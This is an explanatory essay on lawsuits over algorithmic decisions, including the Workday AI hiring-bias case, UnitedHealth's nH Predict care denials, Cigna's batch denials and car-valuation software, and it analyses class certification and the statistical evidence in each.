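On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to also certify the case as a class action. This would be a much bigger step than the 2025 order, because a class binds everyone who does not opt out. The plaintiffs allege bias against Black applicants, women, people over forty and people with disabilities. According to Columbus' BIN 1230, their theory is that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff to recognize desirable applicants, so the AI may reproduce the biases that shaped those workforces. Workday disputes this.

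The software would not need data on anyone's race or age for this to happen. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have signaled his race. In June 2026 Lin also refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through signs such as gaps in their employment history, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday usually answers that its tools consider only qualifications. That is a good answer to a charge of intentional discrimination, but it does not settle a disparate-impact claim, because a qualification that seems neutral can still disadvantage one group more than others.

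Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the arguments in two filings Workday made on November 10, 2026. In the first, Workday opposes class certification and disputes that there is a single policy. It says the plaintiffs challenge three features, which two companies built and trained on different data, and which each customer turns on and configures for itself. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider.

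This objection is serious for a single class covering all three features, but less so for a separate class for each. An expert could test Candidate Skills Match on its own, but Fetch needs a different study. Anyone Fetch harms would be a past applicant it did not bring to a recruiter's attention, and such applicants may never have received a rejection. The customers' settings are a harder problem, because if they change the scores a lot, the plaintiffs would have to show that the bias persists across the common settings.

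In the second filing, Workday asks Lin to decertify the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It argues that for the overwhelming majority of them "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their applications. This is plausible given how people joined, but the employers may have records that show whether the AI did so. Workday also says that none of them has shown an injury traceable to the company. If that is right, they lack standing to sue.

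Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The first criticism damages only the age claim, while the second could affect the race and sex claims too. If Black applicants advance less often at employers that use the software, the cause might be the software, the recruiters or the mix of jobs, and the disparity alone does not show which. An expert with access to the software could test part of the causal claim without any customer's data, by submitting pairs of résumés that differ only in graduation year and comparing the scores.

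The age claim could also fail on a legal question, regardless of the statistics. Workday argues that the federal age law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Lin rejected that argument. In July 2026 she refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running list of decisions in the case. Workday can make the argument again after a final judgment. Lin will hear the plaintiffs' motion for class certification and Workday's motion to decertify on March 9, 2027.

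### A recommendation or a decision

Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools "do not make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control. In its November filing, it calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. Workday argues that because recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an employer's agent.

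Lin had rejected an earlier version of this argument in 2025. Mobley's theory is that the software takes part in the decision, which covers more than automatic rejection. Lin thought a person whom Candidate Skills Match rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, and she left open whether any rating below "strong" would also count. The court's choice of cutoff will affect the statistics because it determines who is in the group.

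An applicant's chances depend heavily on what recruiters do with the ratings. Suppose the software rates 30% of older applicants and 20% of younger ones as "low", and recruiters interview 5% of those rated low and 15% of everyone else. They will then interview 12% of the older applicants and 13% of the younger ones. The 10-point gap in ratings becomes a 1-point gap in interviews, with a selection ratio of 0.92. If the recruiters never look at the ratings, the software doesn't affect who gets an interview.

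So the applicants have to connect age to the ratings and the ratings to the outcomes. One test of the model can establish the first connection for all of them, but the second may differ at every employer. Seyfarth's *18th Annual Workplace Class Action Report* (2022) describes a hiring case against the technology company HCL in which the court refused to certify a class for a similar reason, partly because feedback from HCL's clients might explain why HCL rejected a candidate. Lin's idea of unequal terms may solve this problem for the plaintiffs when they ask for an order changing the software. It is unlikely to help when they ask for money, because an applicant whose recruiter ignored her rating lost nothing as a result of the rating.

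If the software's records include a finer score behind its labels, an expert could compare applicants who just missed a "good" rating with those who just reached it. The two groups should be similar in other ways, so a jump in the interview rate at the boundary would show that recruiters were relying on the label.

### What 112 employers can be compared with

Workday bases one statistical argument on the plaintiffs' sworn declarations, which name 112 employers that had enabled one of the challenged features and nearly 500 that had not. Workday says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups.

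This does weaken the inference that allowed the case to proceed in 2024. If people over forty get nothing but rejections from employers that never turned on the AI, a long run of rejections is poor evidence that the AI was responsible. This pattern also suggests that many of the plaintiffs' rejections had some other cause, such as strong competition or bias among recruiters.

The comparison is much weaker as evidence that the software is harmless. Most job applications are rejected anyway, so the software could do real damage without changing an individual's experience much. In the example where 10% of older and 14% of younger applicants advance, if 12% of each group would have advanced without the software, an older person who sent 50 applications to employers with the feature would expect 45 rejections, compared with 44 from employers without it. She could not notice that difference, but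 across a million applications from older people, 20,000 fewer would advance.

The declarations also come from people who joined a lawsuit because employers had rejected them. These people are not a random sample of applicants, and older applicants who were hired are probably missing. The declarations include no younger applicants for comparison in the age claim. Employers that buy AI screening may differ from other employers. For example, they may receive more applications for each opening, which would lower every applicant's chances.

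A more useful study would compare the gap between older and younger applicants at employers that had the feature on with the gap at employers that had it off. If older applicants trailed by 4 points with the feature on and 1 point with it off, the extra 3 points would be some evidence against the software. The evidence would be stronger if the gap widened at the same employers after they switched the feature on, while the jobs and applicants stayed similar. Both studies need applicants' ages and outcomes, which the plaintiffs have had trouble obtaining.

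## Insurance denials: what a 90% reversal rate proves

The applicants suing Workday have struggled to obtain any figures on outcomes. Patients suing UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, started with one, alleging that people who appeal its denials win more than 90% of the time. The case, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, concerns nH Predict, a program that predicts how much care a patient will need after leaving the hospital.

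The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which are run by private insurers and provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. The plans cover medically necessary stays in skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover from illnesses and injuries. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million. It then estimates how long the patient will stay and sets a target discharge date. If similar patients with a broken hip stayed 17 days on average, the program might predict 17 days for a new patient, even though some of the earlier patients left after 10 days and others after 30. The prediction can therefore be far off for an individual patient even when it is accurate for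 the group.

### What the patients allege

Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for less than three weeks of his nursing care that July and then stopped, although his physical therapist had noted weakness and limited mobility. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let nH Predict override patients' doctors. They say its subsidiary naviHealth, which developed the program, had to keep nursing stays within 1% of the predicted days and disciplined or fired employees who deviated. UnitedHealth denies this in its *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025). On a 17-day prediction, 1% is about four hours, so a target for each patient would leave staff almost no discretion. If the target applied to the average of many stays, an employee could keep one patient ten extra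 days if others went home early. A per-patient target would help the plaintiffs much more, and naviHealth's performance reviews should show which version is closer to the truth.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a different account. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but cannot deny it. Only naviHealth's physicians, who number about 122, can deny care, and the company says they do not rely on nH Predict. The coordinators use the program to plan discharges and to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care.

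Even if all of this is true, the program could affect denials without the physician ever seeing its prediction. A patient with a 14-day prediction may face a review a week earlier than one with a 21-day prediction, and a patient can lose coverage at any review.

### Why the case turns on who made the decision

Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims in February 2025, ruling that the Medicare Act displaces state law on subjects that federal Medicare standards cover (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). To decide whether UnitedHealth had acted in bad faith, for example, he would have had to judge whether its denials were reasonable, a question federal rules already govern.

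Two contract claims survived. One is that UnitedHealth broke the written terms of its plans, and the other is that it broke the implied covenant, a duty to act fairly that the law adds to a contract. UnitedHealth wrote in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care. A court can compare that promise with what the company did, without deciding what Medicare should have covered.

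Tunheim also excused the patients from finishing Medicare's four-stage appeals process, which people must normally do before they sue. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth pays the few claims that get near the final stage and issues a new denial whenever a patient wins an appeal, which would keep almost everyone from finishing. Patients who go without care while they appeal may also suffer harm that a later payment cannot repair.

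The ruling makes the 90% figure less important because the plaintiffs' case depends on whether a program or physicians made the decisions. The plaintiffs could win by showing that a program made them, even if many of the denials were medically sound, and could lose if physicians made them, even if most of the denials were wrong.

Errors might still matter when the court calculates damages. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs offer two theories. The first is that members overpaid for plans that lacked the promised review, and this would not depend on whose denial was wrong. The second seeks compensation for losses the breach caused, so a court would probably have to ask which patients would have kept their coverage without the breach. In *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026), UnitedHealth objects to the first theory because many members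 pay no premium and federal regulators approve the plans' rates. Under the "filed rate" doctrine, people cannot use ordinary contract claims to challenge a rate that a regulator has approved.

The proposed class covers members who lost benefits "due to" the use of nH Predict, so the court may also have to separate them from people whose claims a physician would have denied anyway.

### The documents UnitedHealth must produce

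UnitedHealth wanted to begin with whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused, and on March 9, 2026, she ordered the company to produce evidence about the whole proposed class. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over its policies on nursing-facility claims since 2017, documents on the purpose and development of nH Predict, and records of how its internal AI board oversaw the program. The company must also produce evaluations and disciplinary records for the care coordinators and physicians who make recommendations on care. It got a month's extension, to April 29 (Hilton, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim*).

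Elkins did not order UnitedHealth to produce the program's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines. This makes sense for a claim about a broken promise, because emails and performance targets may show better than code who made the decisions. But without the program, an expert cannot rerun old cases through it to see how changing the inputs alters the prediction.

The case is still far from trial. In August 2026 UnitedHealth told the court that neither side had questioned witnesses under oath or begun to argue about class certification. On September 1, Elkins allowed the company to add its filed-rate defense and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). She also asked both sides to propose new dates for later stages. Elkins's earlier *Scheduling Order* (2026) called for the case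 to be ready for trial in December 2027.

### Where the 90% comes from

Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes social media posts still presenting a "90% error rate" as breaking news nearly three years after the suit began.

The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, a figure they derive from the outcomes of appeals. They plead it "upon information and belief", which means they think it is true but do not yet have proof. UnitedHealth replies that the figure seems to describe Medicare Advantage plans across the market rather than its own. The plaintiffs add that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. That rate comes from a study of plans sold to individuals under the Affordable Care Act, whose members are mostly younger and have a different appeals process.

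Suppose both figures are right for UnitedHealth. Out of 100,000 denials, patients appeal 200 and win 180. Nobody has examined the other 99,800. If all of those were proper, UnitedHealth wrongly denied 180 claims, or 0.18%. If all of them were wrong, the total is 99,980. In general, where *a* is the share of denials that patients appeal and *r* is the share of appeals they win, the wrongful share lies between

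lowest = a × r

highest = a × r + (1 − a)

The gap between the two bounds is 1 − *a*, the share of denials that nobody appealed, so a higher success rate on appeal would not narrow it. If patients appealed 10% of 100,000 denials and won 90% of those appeals, the number of wrongful denials could still be anywhere from 9,000 to 99,000.

Patients and their families chose which denials to appeal, which introduces selection bias into the 200 cases. A random sample of that size would be large enough for the plaintiffs to fairly claim an error rate near 90%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

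### Who appeals

People with strong cases have more reason to appeal. A patient who still cannot walk, and whose doctor will write a letter, is more likely to appeal than one who feels nearly ready to go home. The table shows how large this difference in appeal rates would have to be to produce 180 wins in 200 appeals, assuming that every appeal is decided correctly.

| Wrongful denials per 100,000 | Wrongly denied patients who appeal | Properly denied patients who appeal | Ratio |
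|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 0.24% | 0.08% | 3 |
| 50,000 | 0.36% | 0.04% | 9 |
| 25,000 | 0.72% | 0.027% | 27 |
| 10,000 | 1.8% | 0.022% | 81 |

If 10% of the denials were wrong, wrongly denied patients would have to be 81 times as likely to appeal as correctly denied patients to produce a 90% reversal rate. That is hard to believe, since patients often cannot tell whether a denial was justified. If 50% were wrong, they would have to be only nine times as likely to appeal, which seems possible. The 90% reversal rate therefore makes a very low error rate less plausible, provided that the results of appeals are reliable.

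The reversal rate could also understate the share of denials that were wrong, because the sickest patients may not have the help they need to appeal. When UnitedHealth refused to pay for Darlene Buckner's rehabilitation after heart surgery, a hospital case worker appealed for her and won by the next day. Frank Perry's wife, a physician, called the company about one of his denials and got it to approve a rehabilitation hospital. A confused patient who lives alone might have a stronger case than Buckner or Perry and never appeal.

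The named plaintiffs' results do not much resemble a 90% success rate. The outside reviewer that hears Medicare appeals turned Perry down after three separate denials, and it rejected all three of Carol Clemens's appeals over her nursing care. The plaintiffs are not a random sample either, since people who win and get their care have less reason to sue.

### What a reversal shows

An appeal can succeed even if the original decision was reasonable, because the patient's doctor may send the reviewer test results or therapy notes that the insurer did not have. Lokken's family alleges something worse, that UnitedHealth had the therapist's notes and did not read them. A reversal would count the same way in the statistics in either case.

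The correct coverage decision can also change within days. After surgeons immobilized her leg, Glennette Kell won an appeal on September 27, 2023. On October 10, the same organization decided that she no longer needed skilled nursing, although she said she still could not walk. One or both decisions may have been mistaken, or her condition may have changed enough to justify both.

The plaintiffs also allege that when a case reaches an administrative law judge, at the third stage of appeal, UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay. This weakens their 90% figure, because a patient's win is little evidence of whether the denial was wrong if the company simply gave up, perhaps to avoid a ruling. The figure combines these cases with internal appeals, so a court would need separate rates for each stage.

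A reversal also doesn't measure the accuracy of nH Predict. To do that, an expert would have to compare the days of care the program predicted with the days patients needed. Records of actual stays don't reliably show how many days patients needed. If UnitedHealth stops paying on day 17 because the program predicted 17 days, and the patient goes home because she cannot afford to stay, her recorded stay will match the prediction even if she needed more care.

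### What the company knew

The appeal figures are better evidence of what UnitedHealth knew than of how many of its denials were wrong. An insurer that loses nine out of ten appeals has good reason to check some of the denials that nobody appealed, even without an unbiased estimate of the error rate, just as a car maker should investigate when nearly every returned car has the same fault. If UnitedHealth saw such results for years and never looked further, a jury could infer that it did not want to know.

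To show knowledge, the appeal results must be UnitedHealth's own, and the company must have seen them. A market-wide reversal rate would be a much weaker warning to any one insurer. This evidence also became less useful when Judge Tunheim dismissed the bad-faith insurance claim. Knowledge may still help the plaintiffs show a breach of the implied covenant of good faith, but an ordinary breach of contract doesn't require it.

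### A study that could settle the question

An expert could estimate the true error rate by reviewing a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. UnitedHealth has offered the plaintiffs claims data for the proposed class and a sample of its administrative records, so a full list to draw from should exist. Neither side's lawyers could be allowed to choose which records are reviewed.

Clinicians would then read each file and decide whether the patient still met Medicare's criteria on the day coverage ended. They should not know what the insurer decided, what nH Predict predicted or what happened to the patient afterwards. Clemens had a brain bleed within a week of going home, and a reviewer who knew that would find it hard to call her discharge safe. Including some approved stays would keep reviewers from assuming that every file was a denial. Two clinicians should review each file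 separately, because if they often disagree, the error rate will depend heavily on who is reviewing.

The reviewers would first see only what UnitedHealth had when it denied the claim, and then any later documents. A denial that looks wrong on the first reading is the insurer's mistake. If it looks wrong only after the reviewers see the later documents, an incomplete file may have caused the denial, though the insurer might have been at fault for not asking for more.

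If the clinicians found that 30% of 385 such denials were wrong, the estimated number of wrong denials among all 100,000, including the 180 successful appeals, would be roughly 25,600 to 34,700. That is much more useful than a range of 180 to 99,980. But any one patient would still have only about a 30% chance of having been wronged, so the estimate would fail Justice Kennedy's test from the Tyson case as proof of her individual claim.

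For the contract claims, it is more important to separate the program's influence from the physicians' judgment. An expert could give physicians the same files with different predictions, assigned at random. If 40% of them ended coverage when the prediction was 14 days and 25% when it was 21, the prediction would account for the 15-point difference. The physicians might behave differently at work, though, where they may have targets to meet.

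If past records showed that coverage ended on the predicted date far more often than the blinded clinicians thought appropriate, this would suggest that staff were following the program. This pattern would also be evidence of UnitedHealth's practice toward everyone, so it would suit a class action better than an error rate would.

Elkins's order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This suggests that the program increased denials, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, and the pandemic began the next year. A better comparison would use inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals, where naviHealth also manages care but says it does not use nH Predict. If denials rose much faster at nursing facilities than at these, the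 program would be a more likely cause. Elkins refused to order the production of documents on practices at the other facilities because the program was not in use there, which will make this comparison harder.

UnitedHealth says that since May 2023 its care coordinators have not used nH Predict when deciding whether to approve care in advance. An expert could run another test by checking whether advance denials fell after that date while denials during ongoing stays did not.

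Insurers can also be compared with each other. In *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), five members of Humana's Medicare Advantage plans accuse the company of using nH Predict in place of doctors. If the program made the same predictions for similar patients at two insurers, but one insurer denied far more care, the difference would probably come from how its staff used the program.

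### A second per claim at Cigna

The plaintiffs in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in 2023, rely instead on how little time doctors allegedly spent on each denial. They allege that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to flag claims whose diagnosis was not on its list of accepted conditions for the test or procedure. Doctors then allegedly signed off on the denials in batches, rejecting more than 300,000 claims over two months and spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes this description of its process.

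At that rate, the doctors spent 100 hours on all 300,000 claims. That is enough time to spend two minutes each on at most 3,000 claims, or 1%, even if they spent none on the rest. So if the figure is accurate, at least 99% of the claims got less than two minutes of a doctor's attention. Selection bias isn't a concern because the average covers every denial, not only those that patients appealed.

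That is strong evidence about whether a doctor reviewed the claims individually, but almost none about whether the denials were correct. A doctor can properly reject a claim in one second if the plan plainly excludes the test, and can still decide wrongly after an hour with the file. Cigna could also argue that doctors exercised their judgment earlier, when they drew up the list. Whether that is enough depends on the plan's terms.

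Similar data would be more relevant to the surviving claims against UnitedHealth than the 90% figure is. If naviHealth's computers logged how long its physicians had each file open before denying care, the plaintiffs could test the promise that physicians make the decisions. The company would have difficulty explaining a few seconds per file. Twenty minutes would help its defense, although a physician can read a file carefully and still defer to the predicted date.

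## When software treats everyone alike but harms only some: credit files and car valuations

If Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, patients can prove the same fact about every denial. But a company can treat everyone the same way and harm only some of them. Courts have struggled with this in two groups of lawsuits, one over false terrorist alerts in credit files and the other over software that values wrecked cars.

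### The alerts at TransUnion

The US Treasury keeps a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals with whom American companies generally may not do business. TransUnion, one of the country's three main credit bureaus, sold lenders a service that checked loan applicants against the list. According to Jackson & Campbell's *SCOTUS Opinion*, the people who sued TransUnion had alerts in their files because they shared a first and last name with a listed criminal. Sergio Ramirez learned of his alert when he tried to buy a car. Class Defense Blog reports that the alert made it hard for him to get a loan, embarrassed him in front of his family and led him to cancel a vacation.

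Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to keep reports accurate. His class consisted of the 8,185 people who, between January and July 2011, received a letter from TransUnion about an alert. Both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential creditors during those months, according to Quimbee's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. A jury awarded the class about $60 million, or roughly $7,300 each. An appeals court reduced the award to about $40 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Supreme Court Reverses Class Action Award Against TransUnion* (2021).

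In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only the 1,853 class members whose inaccurate alerts had been sent to outside companies had standing to sue over them. Justice Kavanaugh held that even when Congress gives people a right to sue, they must have suffered a concrete harm similar to one that courts have traditionally recognized. He compared the alerts to defamation, in which a false statement damages a reputation only once somebody else receives it. The class had not shown that any outside company received the alerts about the other 6,332 members. Only Ramirez had standing to bring the class's separate claims about the format of TransUnion's letters.

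The 6,332 had a statistical argument that many of their reports had been sent out too. Their claims covered 46 months, but the agreed figure covered only seven, so TransUnion had probably sent out many more reports in the other 39. If every member had the same 23% chance in each seven-month stretch, about 80% of members would have had a report sent out over the whole period. But people don't all apply for credit equally often, and someone who never applies may never have a report sent out. Kavanaugh took the argument seriously but found the inference too weak. That seems right, since TransUnion's own records could have provided better evidence than an average.

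Justice Thomas replied for the four dissenters that American courts had long let people sue over a violation of their private rights without proof of further harm. He also thought it common sense that a letter linking someone to a list of terrorists is harmful in itself. Justice Kagan added that the risk of a company that sells credit reports selling these was not speculative. Her point is strong for people who were likely to apply for credit, but it does not establish how many of the 6,332 were.

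TransUnion's records at least allowed the Court to divide the class cleanly. Owners of wrecked cars have no such list.

### How software values a wrecked car

When a car isn't worth repairing, the insurer usually declares it a total loss and pays its "actual cash value", roughly the market price just before the crash. Many insurers use software that finds similar cars for sale nearby, adjusts their prices for differences such as mileage, and averages the results. The software also takes a percentage off advertised prices because buyers often haggle. Owners argue that online price comparison has made haggling rare, so the cut underpays them. Insurance Journal (2025) lists Progressive, State Farm, USAA, Allstate and GEICO among the insurers that owners have sued for undervaluing cars.

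One of the leading rulings is *Clippinger v. State Farm Automobile Insurance Company* (2026), from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee and three nearby states. It concerned State Farm's valuation of Jessica Clippinger's 2017 Dodge minivan. The software found four similar vans advertised for $15,800 to $18,803 and cut their prices by 5%, or $790 to $940. After further adjustments, it valued her van at $14,490, which State Farm paid.

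She later sued, and three appraisers valued the van at $14,432, about $17,757 and $18,476. Two of them agreed on the highest figure, which was binding under the policy, and State Farm paid her over $4,000 more, including taxes. State Farm had originally overpaid her by $58 according to one appraiser's estimate, and underpaid her by nearly $4,000 according to another's. The 5% cut accounted for less than $1,000 of that underpayment.

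Progressive's software varies the cut by model, year and area. The cut averages 6.7%, according to the Third Circuit's *Drummond v. Progressive Specialty Insurance Co* (2025). The Seventh Circuit's *Heather Schroeder v. Progressive Paloverde Insurance Company* (2025) explains how the data company J.D. Power calculated it. J.D. Power compared advertised prices with sale prices but discarded every sale above the advertised price as an outlier. Until mid-2021, it also discarded every sale at exactly the advertised price.

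Suppose dealers advertise ten cars at $10,000 each. Six sell for $10,000, three for $9,500 and one for $10,300. The average sale price is $9,880, so the average discount is 1.2%. If J.D. Power keeps only the three cars that sold for less, the average discount becomes 5%. This selection bias is built into the software, and an expert could demonstrate it once for everyone, although its size may differ between car models and areas.

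### Three owners and one 5% cut

Even proof that the cut is baseless may not show who was underpaid. In this example, cars sell for their advertised prices, and the software produces identical reports for three owners.

| | Owner A | Owner B | Owner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's value before the cut | $16,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Payment after the 5% cut | $15,200 | $15,200 | $15,200 |
| What the car was really worth | $16,000 | $15,200 | $18,000 |
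| Underpayment | $800 | $0 | $2,800 |

The software valued A's car correctly apart from the $800 cut. It missed old damage to B's car and so overvalued it by $800, which cancelled out the cut. It also missed C's new engine, which undervalued the car by another $2,000. Refunding the $800 to all three would compensate A correctly, overpay B by $800 and leave C $2,000 short.

The number of owners like B depends on how accurate the rest of the software is. Suppose its other errors average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1,000. An $800 cut then leaves about 79% of owners underpaid. In a class of 90,000, the size of Clippinger's, about 19,000 people would have received fair value or more. With a standard deviation of $300, fewer than 400 would have. An insurer that relies on owners like B therefore has to argue that its own software often makes large mistakes.

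### Why the appeals courts refused to certify

In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit ruled against Clippinger's class by ten votes to seven. Judge Murphy accepted for the sake of argument that whether the cut reflects the used-car market is a question common to the class. But State Farm had promised to pay actual cash value, and its policy did not prohibit such a cut. A customer who received fair value therefore had no claim, however bad the method. A jury would have to value each car, and at half an hour per car, 90,000 valuations would take 45,000 hours. Murphy concluded that these individual questions would predominate over the common one.

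The trial judge had hoped to avoid this with a counterfactual rerun, which runs the same inputs through a corrected version of the system. State Farm's software would recalculate every value without the cut, and each owner would receive the difference. Murphy rejected this as another "Trial by Formula", the phrase from the Wal-Mart ruling. The policy and Tennessee's rules allowed State Farm to use other evidence to show that it had paid B enough, and the rerun would remove that right. It would also limit C to $800.

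Other appeals courts had reasoned similarly about Progressive. In July 2025 the Third Circuit reversed the certification of two Pennsylvania classes, and the Seventh Circuit did the same for an Indiana class. The Seventh Circuit found that Progressive's policy required it to pay a certain amount but not to use a certain method. The patients suing UnitedHealth have an advantage on this point because their plan documents also included a promise about method, specifically about who would decide on care.

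In *Lynn Freeman v. Progressive Direct Insurance Company* (2025), the Fourth Circuit reversed the certification of a South Carolina class by two votes to one. The majority added that Freeman herself lacked standing. She owed about $30,000 on a car that Progressive valued at $20,532, and she had other insurance to cover the rest of the loan, so a higher valuation would not have left her better off. Judge Berner answered that Progressive still owed her the money, even if she had to pass it on to the other insurer. Berner's view is better if Progressive did underpay her, since her decision to buy extra insurance should not reduce what Progressive owes. The full court declined to review the ruling (Patti, 2025, *4th Circ. Won't Review Reversal Of Car Valuation Class Cert*).

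In September 2025, a Ninth Circuit panel voted two to one in *Ambrosio v. Progressive Preferred Insurance Co* to uphold a refusal to certify an Arizona class. Progressive had evidence that its software valued at least two class members' cars more highly than other sources did. A court can learn very little from two cars about how common owners like B are, but the majority thought they showed that Progressive's defense was more than hypothetical.

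### Why other judges would have let the owners sue together

Judge Gibbons, writing for the seven dissenters in the Sixth Circuit, noted that State Farm's witnesses and Clippinger agreed that the other steps of the valuation were correct. If only the cut is in dispute, a jury that finds it baseless knows that State Farm underpaid every class member, and by how much. On this view, there are no owners like B unless State Farm rejects its own valuations.

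She also criticized the idea, accepted by the Third Circuit, that later upward adjustments can cancel out a bad cut. Suppose the advertised cars average $16,000 and the owner's car is in unusually good condition, which adds $800. The correct value is $16,800, but with the cut the owner gets $16,000. The owner is still $800 short, because the car's condition justified the addition anyway. Gibbons is right about accurate adjustments, but B's extra $800 was a mistake, and without it B would have had no claim to more than $15,200.

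State law determines whether an insurer can benefit from such a mistake. In an earlier case about damaged homes in Kentucky, the Sixth Circuit let a class reclaim an illegal deduction because Kentucky law treated any overvaluation elsewhere as an error in the customer's favor. In *Jama v. State Farm* (2024), the Ninth Circuit allowed a class to challenge State Farm's haggling cut in Washington state. It refused a class for a cut based on the car's condition, a type of cut that Washington law permitted. The Ninth Circuit later explained that Washington law banned haggling cuts outright, so the court could measure everyone's loss by adding the cut back.

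Gibbons warned that the majority's approach could protect even absurd methods. State Farm conceded that a court might have to refuse certification even if an insurer had orangutans pick the values or threw darts at a board. The objection is serious because an insurer with a random method would have more customers like B and C than one with a careful method, and so a stronger argument against certifying a class.

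Owners can still ask for an appraisal or sue individually, but few are likely to. Judge Bush, who voted with the majority, thought a typical claim was worth at most a few thousand dollars and that a lawyer was unlikely to take one. He feared that a class action would be no better, because State Farm could demand an appraisal of all 90,000 cars and pass the cost on through higher premiums.

The right to individual valuations protects State Farm mainly because most customers would never seek one. Suppose the cut is $800 and the other errors have a standard deviation of $1,000. Refunding the cut to everyone would cost $800 per car. If every underpaid owner instead sued and recovered her exact loss, the average cost across the whole class would be about $920 per car, because owners like C would get more than $800 and nobody would have to pay anything back.

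A class used the rerun at a trial in Arkansas, where a jury found in June 2025 that State Farm had broken its contracts with every member by applying the same cut. The jury set each member's damages at the difference between the software's values with and without the cut. The judge expected any individual hearings to take about two weeks, and in March 2026 he gave preliminary approval to a settlement. The case shows that the method is workable, but not that State Farm had to accept it as the only evidence of value. A federal court in Alabama also certified a class against Progressive in 2024, and the appeals court declined to step in, according to Alston & Bird's *Insurance Insights* (2024).

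Clippinger had initially won her appeal before a divided panel. Inside Class Actions' *Valuation and Standing* (2025) reported that the panel's decision to uphold her class broke with five other appeals courts and treated a breach of contract as enough for standing. The full court threw out that decision before ruling against her.

Newer cases have followed the majority. In September 2026, Chief Judge Renée Bumb refused to certify a New Jersey class against GEICO (Simpson, 2026, *GEICO Avoids Class Action Over Totaled Vehicle Payouts in New Jersey*). The software in that case lowered values to reflect the condition of privately owned cars. Bumb relied partly on a 2024 appeals ruling that only people who received less than actual cash value have standing, even if the insurer's process was flawed. The plaintiff, Jessica Dinicola-Ortiz, can continue with her own claim. A class would have faced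 an extra difficulty because a cut for condition may be right for a worn car but wrong for a well-kept one.

### How many unharmed people a class can include

Under TransUnion, every class member must have standing to recover damages in federal court. The Supreme Court left open whether a judge can certify a class that still includes unharmed members, and lower courts disagree. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to certify a class of companies that accused freight railroads of fixing prices, partly because the companies' own statistical model showed no harm to 12.7% of them.

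The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, was more permissive in *Olean Wholesale Grocery Cooperative v. Bumble Bee Foods* (2022). Buyers of canned tuna accused the main producers of fixing prices. Their expert used a regression to estimate what buyers would have paid without the conspiracy, and found an average overcharge of about 10%. When he applied the model to individual buyers, 94.5% had made at least one purchase above the predicted price. The producers' expert replied that buyers differed widely despite the average, and that separate analyses did not show an overcharge for 28% of them.

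The court upheld certification and refused to set a maximum share of unharmed members. A judge should ask whether individual questions will overwhelm the common ones, and a jury can decide whose expert is right. The 28% figure was also weaker evidence than it looked, because a buyer who made only a few purchases may have been overcharged and still have too little data for a significant result. The court applied the test from the Tyson overtime case and found that a buyer suing alone could have used the same regression. That finding is more plausible for tuna than it would be for used cars, because a price-fixing agreement can raise prices across a whole market, while errors in car valuations vary from one car to the next.

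The Supreme Court agreed to settle the question in *Labcorp v. Davis*, a suit by blind patients who could not use the check-in kiosks at a chain of medical laboratories. Labcorp objected that the class included people who had never tried to use one (Orrick, *Supreme Court Declines to Resolve Circuit Split on Certifying Classes*, 2025). On June 5, 2025, after hearing argument, the Court dismissed the case without deciding it. Much of the argument had concerned a change in the class definition, which raised doubts about whether Labcorp had appealed the right order (Reed Smith, *SCOTUS declines to address standards for certification of damages classes*).

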